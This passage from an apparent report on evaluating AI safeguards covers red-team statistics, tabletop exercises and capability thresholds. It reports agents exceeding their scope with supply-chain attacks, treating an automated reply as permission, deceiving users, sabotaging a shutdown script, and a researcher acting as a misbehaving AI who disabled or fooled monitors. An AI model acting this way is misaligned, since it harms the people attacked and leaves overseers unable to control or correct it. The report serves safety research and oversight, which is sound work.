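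Before the test, the developer writes down that the safeguard will pass if the one-sided 95% upper bound on s is at most 10%. This bound is the highest value of s still reasonably compatible with the results. Testers with the criminals' budget and access then make 30 independent attempts to get the model's help.

If none of them succeeds, the upper bound is the value of s at which 30 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

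(1 − s)^30 = 0.05, which gives s = 9.5%

Suppose a safeguard passes only if the 95% upper confidence bound on s, the true rate at which attempts to defeat it succeed, is below 10%. It passes if none of 30 attempts succeeds. If one succeeds, the observed rate is just 3.3%, but the upper bound is 14.9%, because at that value of s there would be at most one success in 30 attempts only 5% of the time. The safeguard therefore fails, although s may well be below 10%.

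This is a strict test. A developer that wants to allow for one success can plan 46 attempts instead, since one success in 46 gives an upper bound of 9.9%. The longer test passes good safeguards more often while remaining about as hard on bad ones:

| True value of s | Chance of passing: 30 attempts, no success allowed | Chance of passing: 46 attempts, one success allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 92% |
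| 2% | 55% | 77% |
| 5% | 21% | 32% |
| 10% | 4% | 5% |
| 15% | under 1% | under 1% |

A safeguard with an s of 5% is twice as good as it needs to be and still fails the shorter test about four times in five. The developer may want to run the test again after an unlucky result, but repeated tests make the bound meaningless. With an s of exactly 10%, each round of 30 attempts has a 4% chance of passing, and ten rounds have a 35% chance of producing at least one pass. The developer therefore has to set the number of attempts and define an attempt and a success in advance, then report every round.

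### Attackers who copy each other

The bound of 9.5% is valid only if the 30 attempts are independent. Suppose ten testers make three attempts each, and each tester uses the same idea every time. If a tester's attempts always succeed or fail together, the test contains ten independent observations instead of 30. The upper bound after a clean result is then 26%, and the safeguard fails. Organisers can reduce this problem by recruiting testers with different backgrounds, keeping them apart, and counting testers instead of attempts when each tester's results are similar.

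After release, attackers' attempts are not independent, because criminals watch what works for others and some sell what they find. Suppose each attempt has only a 1% chance of discovering a way past the safeguard. If the year's 200 attempts are independent, on average two of them get the model's help and the added harm is $300,000. If instead the first group to succeed shares its method with everyone, and the method keeps working, there is an 87% chance that some group will find one during the year. On average, 114 of the 200 attempts then get help, s is 57%, and the added harm is about $17 million. The same safeguard would have had about a three-in-four chance of passing the 30-attempt test.

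Faster repair greatly reduces the added harm. If the developer closes each shared method after one month, s falls to about 14% and the added harm to a little over $4 million, which still exceeds the tolerance. Closing each method after two weeks reduces the added harm to about $2.2 million. A requirement for the hospital safeguard should therefore set a maximum repair time as well as a maximum s, and the developer should test both.

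Clymer and colleagues know that people will find and share jailbreaks after release. They keep the independence assumption in the uplift model and address sharing through the continuing red team and the one-month rule. A pre-release risk estimate therefore does not include the effect of shared jailbreaks, and the safety case depends on how well the developer can detect and respond to them.

### METR's test of monitoring inside AI companies

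A threat model can also treat the AI system as the adversary. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, which evaluates frontier models, studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment". A rogue deployment is a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored the models.

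METR divided the question into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). The evidence on capabilities in its *Progress Report* (2026) included six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

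In the most direct test of a safeguard, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, played the part of a misbehaving AI model, and tried to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher's notes and brainstorming were private, whereas a company can read an AI agent's reasoning. METR concluded that monitors with access to those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors.

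Using a person in place of the model is a sensible precaution, because a person is probably better at planning and concealment than the agents of early 2026. But the favourable conclusion depends on the agents needing to reason in words that a monitor can read. METR found that the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks. If later models can do the same work without writing out their plans, the researcher's success becomes the more relevant result.

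METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It graded the danger without using a numerical pass mark, so none of the four companies passed or failed.

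The arrangement also limited what METR could report. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their confidential information and, until they approved its use, could leave the pilot silently. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment. A developer deciding whether its own safeguards are sufficient would need an evaluator that can report more freely.

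### The Astra simulations

In September 2026, AISI published results from simulated tests it had run on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The scenario was a security test with a limited set of permitted targets. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, against targets outside that set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The tests involved no live systems.

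AISI had switched off one of the model's main safeguards, the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this activity, so the percentages cannot show whether the released product would do the same. The tests did cover two weaker safeguards. AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. A human approval step also offers little protection if nobody is there to refuse. Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, in some cases even though its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

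The zero for GPT-5.5 needs the same caution as a clean result in the hospital test. No attacks in 30 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, and no attacks in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. According to Help Net Security, AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were not real. A model might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is at stake, or behave better because it suspects a test. More runs would not remove this error, because all of them share the same artificial setting. Clymer and colleagues have to assume that their assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. They support this assumption partly by observing, in 2025, that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. A developer would have to check that again for every new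 model.

AISI had some evidence beyond simulations that the Astra scenario was plausible. During one of its routine cyber evaluations in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

An AISI exercise from December 2026 measures model capability rather than safeguards. Zero Energy is a simulated network of a fictional research company, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without any login credentials. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429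 for GPT-6 Astra.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. For this network and starting position, 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower confidence bound of 78% on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

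The network differed from a real company's in ways that helped the models. A configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended, and no security team was watching or responding. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Results also vary with the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that used current commercial software and hardware, found large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges but no success on "elite" ones.

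For the hospital developer, a result like Zero Energy's would first change the threat model. Suppose that criminals succeeded 20% of the time with a new model's help, up from 5% with the old model's. Without safeguards, the added harm would be 200 × 0.18 × $5 million = $180 million a year. To stay within the $3 million tolerance, the developer would have to show that s was no higher than 1.7%, which would take 179 clean attempts instead of about 30. An unchanged safeguard that passed with the old model would therefore have to pass a much harder test with the new one.

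AISI has also tested removing dangerous material from a model's training data as a safeguard. In October 2026, it reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but might not withstand fine-tuning, which is further training by the user. The safeguard may therefore pass or fail depending on whether the threat model includes attackers who can fine-tune the model.

### What a clean result is worth

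Red teaming can prove that a safeguard has a weakness but not that it has none, because a team that fails may have lacked time, skill or the right idea. Developers accept this too. In a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". AISI says that assessing a model fully also requires finding failures that earlier models have not shown, and calls this an urgent open question.

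One reply is that a developer usually needs to show only that finding a weakness takes more effort than the attackers in the threat model will make, not that no weakness exists. A red team can measure that effort. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), reports that the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system that AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Several hours of skilled work might discourage a curious amateur, but it is very little work for a criminal group that expects to get millions of dollars from a hospital.

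Measurements of attacker effort can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once attackers have a tool like that, the hours that human testers needed before it existed are no longer a good guide to the effort an attack takes. Continuous red-teaming, unlike a single test before release, may let the developer discover the change before attackers have made much use of it.

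The other reply, a statistical one, is that thirty clean attempts can show that s is probably below 10%, which is enough to meet the hospital requirement, even though they do not show that s is zero. This is a good answer when the harm is limited, the attempts are independent and the testers resemble the attackers. It does not cover a kind of attack that none of the testers thought of, because the bound applies only to attempts like the ones they made.

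The statistical reply also becomes impractical as the harm grows. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n. For a harm so severe that the developer can tolerate the model helping in only one attempt in 100,000, the developer therefore needs about 300,000 attempts without a success. No human red team can make that many, and automated attempts are unlikely to be independent. For harms this severe, the developer also needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the model cannot provide the help even without safeguards, or evidence of barriers elsewhere in the pathway that do not depend on the model.

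## Testing plans and policies in tabletop exercises and war games

Some safeguards are actions that people have to take. In the hospital example, closing each shared jailbreak within two weeks kept the added harm below the tolerance. This requires someone to notice the attacks, someone with authority to act, and the hospitals, police and developer to share what they know. Unlike attacking a filter 30 times, a tabletop exercise or war game can test these steps, because the people responsible for a plan have to use it.

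Suppose a health ministry has a plan for these attacks, again with invented details. Under the plan, the minister declares an emergency if criminals lock three hospitals in the same calendar month. The ministry can then move patients between regions, and the model's developer must hand over its records on suspicious accounts.

### From the question to the opening situation

The organisers first need a question that the exercise can answer, such as "Can the minister decide within six hours of the third attack, using only the information the plan provides?" They can write down the six-hour limit beforehand and time the decision. "Does the plan work?" is too broad. Yuna Huh Wong, a war-gaming researcher, recommends a single objective in RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), because a game with several often achieves none of them well. She also warns against combining different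 levels of decision. If the hospital game covers both the minister's choices and the repair of the hospitals' computers, the players may concentrate on one and neglect the other.

The roles depend on the question the exercise is meant to answer. A decision on the emergency involves the minister, the ministry's head of emergencies, a hospital manager, a police officer and someone from the developer. Ideally, the people who hold these jobs play themselves. Substitutes need to know the job well. Wong thinks many professional games go badly because the players know too little about some critical part of the problem. Even informed players can struggle with some roles. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that US citizens found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

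The people who write a plan should not choose all the players. According to Wong, organisations that sponsor a game to examine their own ideas do not usually invite people who are hostile to those ideas. A hospital manager who thinks the plan is unworkable would be a useful player for that reason.

The opening situation should contain exactly what the players would know at that moment. In the hospital game, criminals have locked the computers at two hospitals, and a third has reported a "computer fault" that may be an attack. Players also need to know how the imagined world differs from their own. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) set the exercise in *Infinite Potential* 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that anything the scenario did not mention was the same as today.

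*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) recommends making a game as realistic as possible but leaving out factors unrelated to its purpose, because they can obscure what the organisers want to see. The hospital game needs the ministry's real contact list, since an out-of-date phone number could cause an hour's delay, but it doesn't need an accurate description of the criminals' software.

### Turns and adjudication

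In each turn, players receive a briefing, discuss it and make decisions. The next turn is set later in the crisis and should change something the plan depends on. For example, in the second turn of the hospital game, players might learn that the criminals have switched to a model they run on their own computers, so the developer has no records to hand over.

Players may behave differently if they know which turn is the last. For example, a player acting as a minister can declare an emergency ten minutes before the game ends, knowing they won't have to deal with the consequences. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) accepted this drawback in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* because they had to fit their board game into events of fixed length.

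Organisers also choose how to handle adjudication, the war-gaming term for deciding what the players' decisions lead to. The simplest option is to skip it and write every turn in advance, so that the story continues in the same way whatever the players do. This takes few resources and gives every group the same problem, but it cannot show whether a decision would have helped.

With free adjudication, umpires use their judgement. If the minister asks the army to lend its field hospitals, an umpire can decide on the spot how many beds that provides, so players can try things the designers never considered. But another umpire might give a different answer, and one who helped write the plan may be generous to it. Letchford and colleagues object that umpires' rulings introduce bias and make it impossible to repeat a game exactly.

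Rigid adjudication uses written rules, tables or dice to determine the outcome. Two groups that make the same decision face the same odds, so their results are easier to compare. However, the rules cover only the actions the designers foresaw, and players can spend so much effort learning the rules that this alone makes them play badly. Many games combine the two methods. In the hospital game, a table could set how long it takes to move patients, while an umpire rules on unexpected requests and records the reason for each ruling.

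Umpires can make mistakes even when the rules are rigid. Rubel gives the example of an umpire who looks up a battle's result in the wrong table, so every later decision is based on a false result. He calls such defects game artifacts. If the hospital umpire forgets that the third hospital has working backups, the crisis that follows comes from the umpire's error and can't be used to judge the plan.

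### Human and AI players

Experts who can play an adversary convincingly are scarce, and each brings their own biases. An AI player is cheaper and always available. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a trial that the National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia, in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. The game had five turns and covered about 24 hours. The Institute prompted the model to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before each decision.

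The model played coherently. It combined military, diplomatic and economic moves, and it invented a legal justification for the platform that the allies struggled to answer. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model's response split the players into those who wanted to continue and those who wanted restraint.

Experts on Russia found the language model too measured in its role as Russia. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted disproportionately. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation, and partly to language models' tendency to give rational, consensus-style answers. The model also explained what its moves achieved but not why it preferred them to the alternatives, so the players could not tell what Russia wanted.

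The evaluation covered only one game, had no human team playing Russia for comparison, and depended on whether the experts found the model's behaviour plausible. The model was also several generations behind those AISI tested in 2026. A newer model might explain itself better, but it would still be cautious if its instructions rewarded caution.

An AI could play the criminals in many runs of the hospital game at little cost. It would be a poor substitute for the minister, because the ministry wants to know how its own people decide.

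### The record and the debrief

A notetaker should record each decision, its time, the information the players had and the umpire's ruling. If the record contains only the final decision, nobody can later work out why it took, for example, nine hours. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, the notetakers also recorded what players seemed to need from their discussion, even if nobody asked for it. This captures more but depends on the notetaker's interpretation. In the online version of Letchford and colleagues' game, a computer logged every action and message, whereas notetakers at the board version could miss things that players said to each other.

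In the debrief, the facilitator and players look for the causes of what happened. The nine hours might have passed because nobody had the authority to confirm the third attack, because a substitute did not know the minister's job, or because the organisers delivered a briefing late. Only the missing authority would be a reason to change the plan. Wong suggests asking what would have to be true for the group's conclusions to be wrong. Players may otherwise be too sure of the lessons of an exciting game they have just played.

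### Robot Insurgency and the European exercises

Smith and colleagues ran their exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time, and published the results in October. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council in a two-hour session with two turns, both written in advance. One group consisted entirely of current and former government officials, while nine of the 12 players in another were junior analysts.

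In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they did not communicate.

In every run, the response depended on whom the players blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. Because a government could hardly do both, the players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

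Attribution was bound to come up often because the scenario's writers had withheld the attacker's identity. The conflict between the two responses is more informative because it shows the harm a wrong guess could do. But the players had no finished plan to test. They listed what they wanted, including a way to shut down selected systems and a detailed response plan. Smith and colleagues have left giving players these capabilities, or ready-made plans to criticise, for future runs.

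*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., July 2026) reports on three similar exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a crisis in which criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the players' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset.

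The second turn is a good example of one that changes an assumption. It introduced a competing open-weight model that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem, so a plan that relied entirely on a cooperative developer would have failed at this point.

The officials could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. They also did not know how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. These problems appeared in three countries, which suggests that they are not peculiar to one government, though all three groups faced the same scenario.

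### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the longest record of these exercises. Its players lead governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, competing to develop radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and its designers gave it structured rules in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

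Companies in the game often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Theft of models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. The losing side in a race sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Cooperation usually required top-down intervention, such as nationalisation or a public-private partnership, and players often deceived each other even after reaching an agreement. Good outcomes almost always depended on coordination between competitors.

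These findings come from a structured interview that an independent expert conducted with the game's three lead facilitators. Facilitators who have watched dozens of games can recognise patterns that a single group would miss, but they may also remember dramatic games better than dull ones. The frequent races are weak evidence about the real world, because the designers built the game around a race. The difficulty of keeping agreements is more useful for testing a policy. For example, a treaty that depends on every company reporting honestly would have run into trouble in many of these games.

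### Scenario scrutiny

A person working alone can also test a policy by writing a story in which a government adopts it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal for managing advanced AI try to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any actor would do better by behaving differently.

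For example, in one of the Project's draft scenarios, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a superhuman programmer. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They revised the earlier part of the story to include an urgent programme to develop the technology, and this changed their policy priorities.

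The method can also show that a policy misses the main problem. Suppose two companies are racing and the leader suspects its best model is misaligned. The leader may lose control of the model if it continues, but its competitor will overtake it if it stops. A law that makes AI companies liable for damage might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but in the Project's view it does little to resolve this choice. Supporters of liability could answer that it reduces other harms and was never meant to solve this problem. The Project accepts this and suggests that they write a scenario in which liability matters and ask how likely that scenario is.

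Writing a scenario costs much less than assembling 15 officials. But one author chooses every move, including the opponent's, so the scenario can't include a move the author hasn't thought of. The Project also runs a tabletop exercise, which it values partly because each player follows the incentives of an assigned role. In a comment on the post, a reader objects that real leaders sometimes act on ego or whim. Wolfe's experts made a similar complaint about the AI-played Russia, and it applies to any scenario in which everyone behaves sensibly.

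The Project doesn't treat a plausible success story as proof that a policy is good. It compares the story to a builder's blueprint. A client can reject a builder who has no blueprint, but having one isn't enough to win the contract. A detailed story may also make its author overconfident, so the Project wants outside reviewers and policies that would work in several futures.

### What a game can and cannot prove

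Wong argues that a war game can provide evidence against a plan but cannot validate it. A game has too many variables to isolate a cause, and it leaves out too much of the world for success in the game to show that the plan would work in reality. The same players might also get a different result on another day, and sponsors press organisers to produce the outcome the sponsors expect. But if a good scenario and a believable course of events lead to a result that the planners had ruled out, the plan may be wrong.

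Wong also argues that a game cannot produce a complete list of requirements, because each game follows only one path. Robot Insurgency supports this point, since only one of its four groups pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephones and networks that everyone was relying on. An organisation that had run only one of the other three games would have left secure communications off its list. Wong recommends structured brainstorming for a full list and games for finding what the brainstorming missed, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that no one can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him".

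Even a failure is not always good evidence against a plan, since it may be an artifact of the game. Rubel points out that some of what happens in a game is real, which helps to separate the two cases. When players in different rooms have to pass messages to each other, they really do communicate, well or badly. In one homeland-security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally, which was also true outside the game. Similarly, if players in the hospital game find that no one at the ministry can confirm an attack, the ministry has a real problem, but an umpire's ruling that 40 patients died because of the delay is only an estimate.

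No game can show that a plan will work in every future crisis, but repeated runs can test a narrower statistical claim, such as that officials using the plan will miss the six-hour deadline in at most 10% of crises like this one. If only four groups play and all meet the deadline, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 53%. Getting that bound below 10% takes about 30 groups that all meet the deadline, or 360 officials at a dozen per group. Using the same officials again would not help much, because they would already know the scenario.

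Comparing two plans can take far fewer runs. Letchford and colleagues want war games to be run as experiments, in which organisers assign players at random, change one condition at a time and record behaviour with as little interpretation as possible. The organisers must also avoid rules that push players towards a particular result. Letchford and colleagues built SIGNAL, a game in which three fictional countries compete for territory and resources. Some players have only traditional nuclear weapons, while others also have low-yield and electromagnetic ones, so researchers can compare how often each group uses nuclear weapons. Thousands of people have played the game.

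The ministry could use this method to test its three-hospital rule by randomly choosing four of eight groups to receive the rule and letting the other four decide without one. Suppose all four groups with the rule meet the deadline and none of the others do. If the rule made no difference, random assignment would produce this split only once in 70 times. Eight runs can therefore provide good evidence that a rule speeds up decisions in this scenario, if its effect is large.

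An experiment like this answers Wong's objection about causes but not her objection about the real world. To make SIGNAL repeatable, its designers simplified it heavily and recruited some players online. Some of these recruits ignored their goals and pursued a mathematically impossible three-way tie, or used nuclear weapons at random. Officials would probably take the hospital game more seriously, but they would still be deciding without real patients or voters. The experiment also wouldn't show that three hospitals is the right number.

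### The missing response triggers

The European officials wanted thresholds agreed in advance for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without these thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Shamir and colleagues list such thresholds as a priority for preparation, but their published summary gives no values. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted plans and ways to identify the attacker, but did not agree on how many attacks or deaths would trigger a plan. The exercises are therefore evidence that governments lack response triggers, but they do not show where to set them.

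Part of the answer comes from arithmetic. In the hospital example, criminals succeed four times a year without the AI and ten times with its unrestricted help. If the attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that the ministry declares at least one emergency in a year depends on the trigger as follows:

| Hospitals locked in one calendar month | Without the AI: 4 successful attacks a year | With the AI: 10 successful attacks a year |
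|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 93% |
| 3 | 6% | 48% |
| 4 | under 1% | 12% |

With a trigger of two hospitals, the ministry would often declare an emergency in a year when AI had made no difference. With four, it would usually fail to react even if attacks had more than doubled. Three is a compromise, but the ministry would still miss such an increase about half the time. Any of these triggers would be much more likely to work if the criminals shared a method and attacked many hospitals in the same week.

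The best number also depends on what the emergency is for. If the minister mainly wants the developer's records, an unnecessary declaration does little harm, and two may be better. If the main purpose is to move patients, the number should depend on how many hospitals a region can lose. A tabletop exercise can help set it, because a hospital manager might tell the minister that the region can't cope without its only children's hospital, in which case one locked hospital would be enough.

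The rule also has to specify who counts the attacks, what evidence they need, who acts and when the emergency ends. In the opening situation, the third hospital had reported only a "computer fault". If the rule counts only confirmed attacks, the ministry could meet its six-hour deadline and still act a day late, because the six hours don't begin until someone confirms the attack.

### A registry of response plans

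A good trigger helps only if other organisations know what will happen when someone activates it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing harm but neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. It proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority.

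An independent panel would maintain a library of scenarios. For each one, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file an "if-then" plan in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would compare the plans for gaps and overlaps and suggest improvements. Many people could read the scenarios, but only the organisations involved and the authority could see the plans. Drills and real incidents would lead to new or revised scenarios.

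In the hospital case, suppose the ministry's plan assumes it will get the developer's records within an hour, but the developer's plan includes a two-day legal review. Each plan looks reasonable alone, and the conflict might not appear until a crisis. An official with both plans on file could spot it in an afternoon.

Mengesha points out that organisations can disclose their responses without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. He also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a catastrophe. When the players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha argues that they became less confident that others would contribute. Publishing intentions could restore some of that confidence, though AI companies have commercial reasons for secrecy that the players lacked.

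Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. An organisation might also post a bond that it loses if its trigger occurs and it fails to act. But a bond gives the organisation a reason to choose a trigger that is very unlikely to occur, or one so vague that nobody can prove it has occurred. The authority would therefore have to assess the triggers as well as enforce them.

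Mengesha also warns that the scenarios may be too narrow, that companies or officials may influence the panel for their own purposes, and that organisations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out. He thinks an imperfect registry is better than improvising, and that a first version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises. The exercises seem essential because a reviewer can see that two plans conflict but cannot see that an organisation has no one available at night to carry out its plan.

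With the registry, each organisation would still choose its own trigger. The ministry might declare an emergency once three hospitals were affected, while the developer waited for ten, but the registry would at least reveal that difference before an attack.

### Warning levels for loss of control

Signs that people are losing control of an AI system may be much less obvious than a hospital's loss of its records. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a warning system adapted from intelligence work, in which analysts list the signs of a threat in advance and then watch for them. An indicator is a behaviour that could signal a loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour.

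They list seven indicators:

- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developer's
- manipulation of users or operators
- deception
- attempts to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use

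One of their examples comes from Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 experiments. The number, spread and combination of indications determine the warning level:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
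| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or at least two indicators in the same system or context |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, at least three indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they write that all seven indicators have appeared in research and in deployed systems, which rules out levels 0 and 1.

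Above that, the criteria are hard to apply. They don't put numbers on "isolated" or "widespread", and it is often unclear whether a level requires all of its criteria or only one. If one is enough, a laboratory experiment in which a model conceals its aims could count as level 1, because it happened in research, or as level 4, because it involved strategic concealment. The AISI evaluation in which agents acted against real people and organisations is also hard to place, because it was a test but had effects in the outside world. Two governments could announce different levels based on the same evidence, which would recreate the debate that the European officials wanted to avoid.

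The levels also don't specify any actions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues intend them to help companies and governments agree on responses before a crisis, and plan to later publish ways to reduce the risk. Until someone decides who does what at each level, the levels can serve as warnings but not as triggers for a response. Developers and agencies could each use a registry like Mengesha's to state what they would do at level 2, level 3 and so on.

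The most important actions would have to come early. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI systems can act faster than people can respond. They also expect some routes to a loss of control to be unforeseen, and these may not produce any of the seven indicators. A developer that waits until level 4 to decide who may shut down its model could decide too late.

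## Deriving capability thresholds from harmful outcomes

A developer can derive a capability threshold by starting with a harm and working backwards. It asks what stops people from causing the harm today, and what an AI model would have to do to remove that obstacle. In the hospital case, the derivation could take seven steps:

1. Fix the outcome that must not happen. Here, criminals shut down emergency care across a region.
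2. List the scenarios that lead to it. In one, groups of modest skill lock the records of several hospitals in the same week.
3. Find the step that stops most groups today. Most groups that get into a hospital's network never reach the patient records.
4. State what a model would have to do to remove the obstacle. It would have to guide a group from one employee's account to the records system.
5. Word the threshold. "With the model's help, groups of modest skill get from an employee's account to the patient records of a typical hospital in at least 30% of attempts, compared with 10% without AI."
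6. Choose an evaluation that shows when a model is near the threshold. Recruits with similar skills could try the same task in a simulated hospital network.
7. Add a safety margin. The developer starts building safeguards when the rate reaches 20%.

The third step needs an estimate for each stage of the attack. Without AI, 2% of attempts on a hospital succeed. Suppose 20% of attempts get into the network, 10% of those reach the records, and every group that reaches the records can lock them. Perfect AI help with getting into the network would raise the success rate to 10%, while perfect help with reaching the records would raise it to 20%. Reaching the records is the bigger obstacle, so the threshold should describe the ability to help with that stage.

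The step at which most attempts fail can change. If a model made the records easy to reach, most failures would happen earlier, at the step of getting into the network, and the developer would need a second threshold for that step. There are also obstacles that a model can't remove. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has no nuclear threshold yet, partly because the main difficulty in building a nuclear bomb is getting the materials, not the expert knowledge.

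The 30% depends on how much harm the responsible body tolerates, which must be calculated separately. The margin depends on how fast models improve and how long safeguards take to build. If the rate rises by one percentage point a month and the safeguards take six months, the developer needs a margin of six points. It might add four more in case users get better work out of the model than its testers did. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

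The model in the earlier calculations raised the overall success rate from 2% to 5%. This could happen if 25% of attempts got into the network and 20% of those reached the records, in which case the model would already have reached the warning level.

### Meta's route from outcome to test

The second version of Meta's framework, published in April 2026, works backwards from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It includes an outcome only if the outcome is plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These four criteria resemble the Frontier Model Forum's. An outcome counts as plausible only if Meta can simulate at least one scenario for it. Meta prefers to start from outcomes because they change less than AI models' capabilities do.

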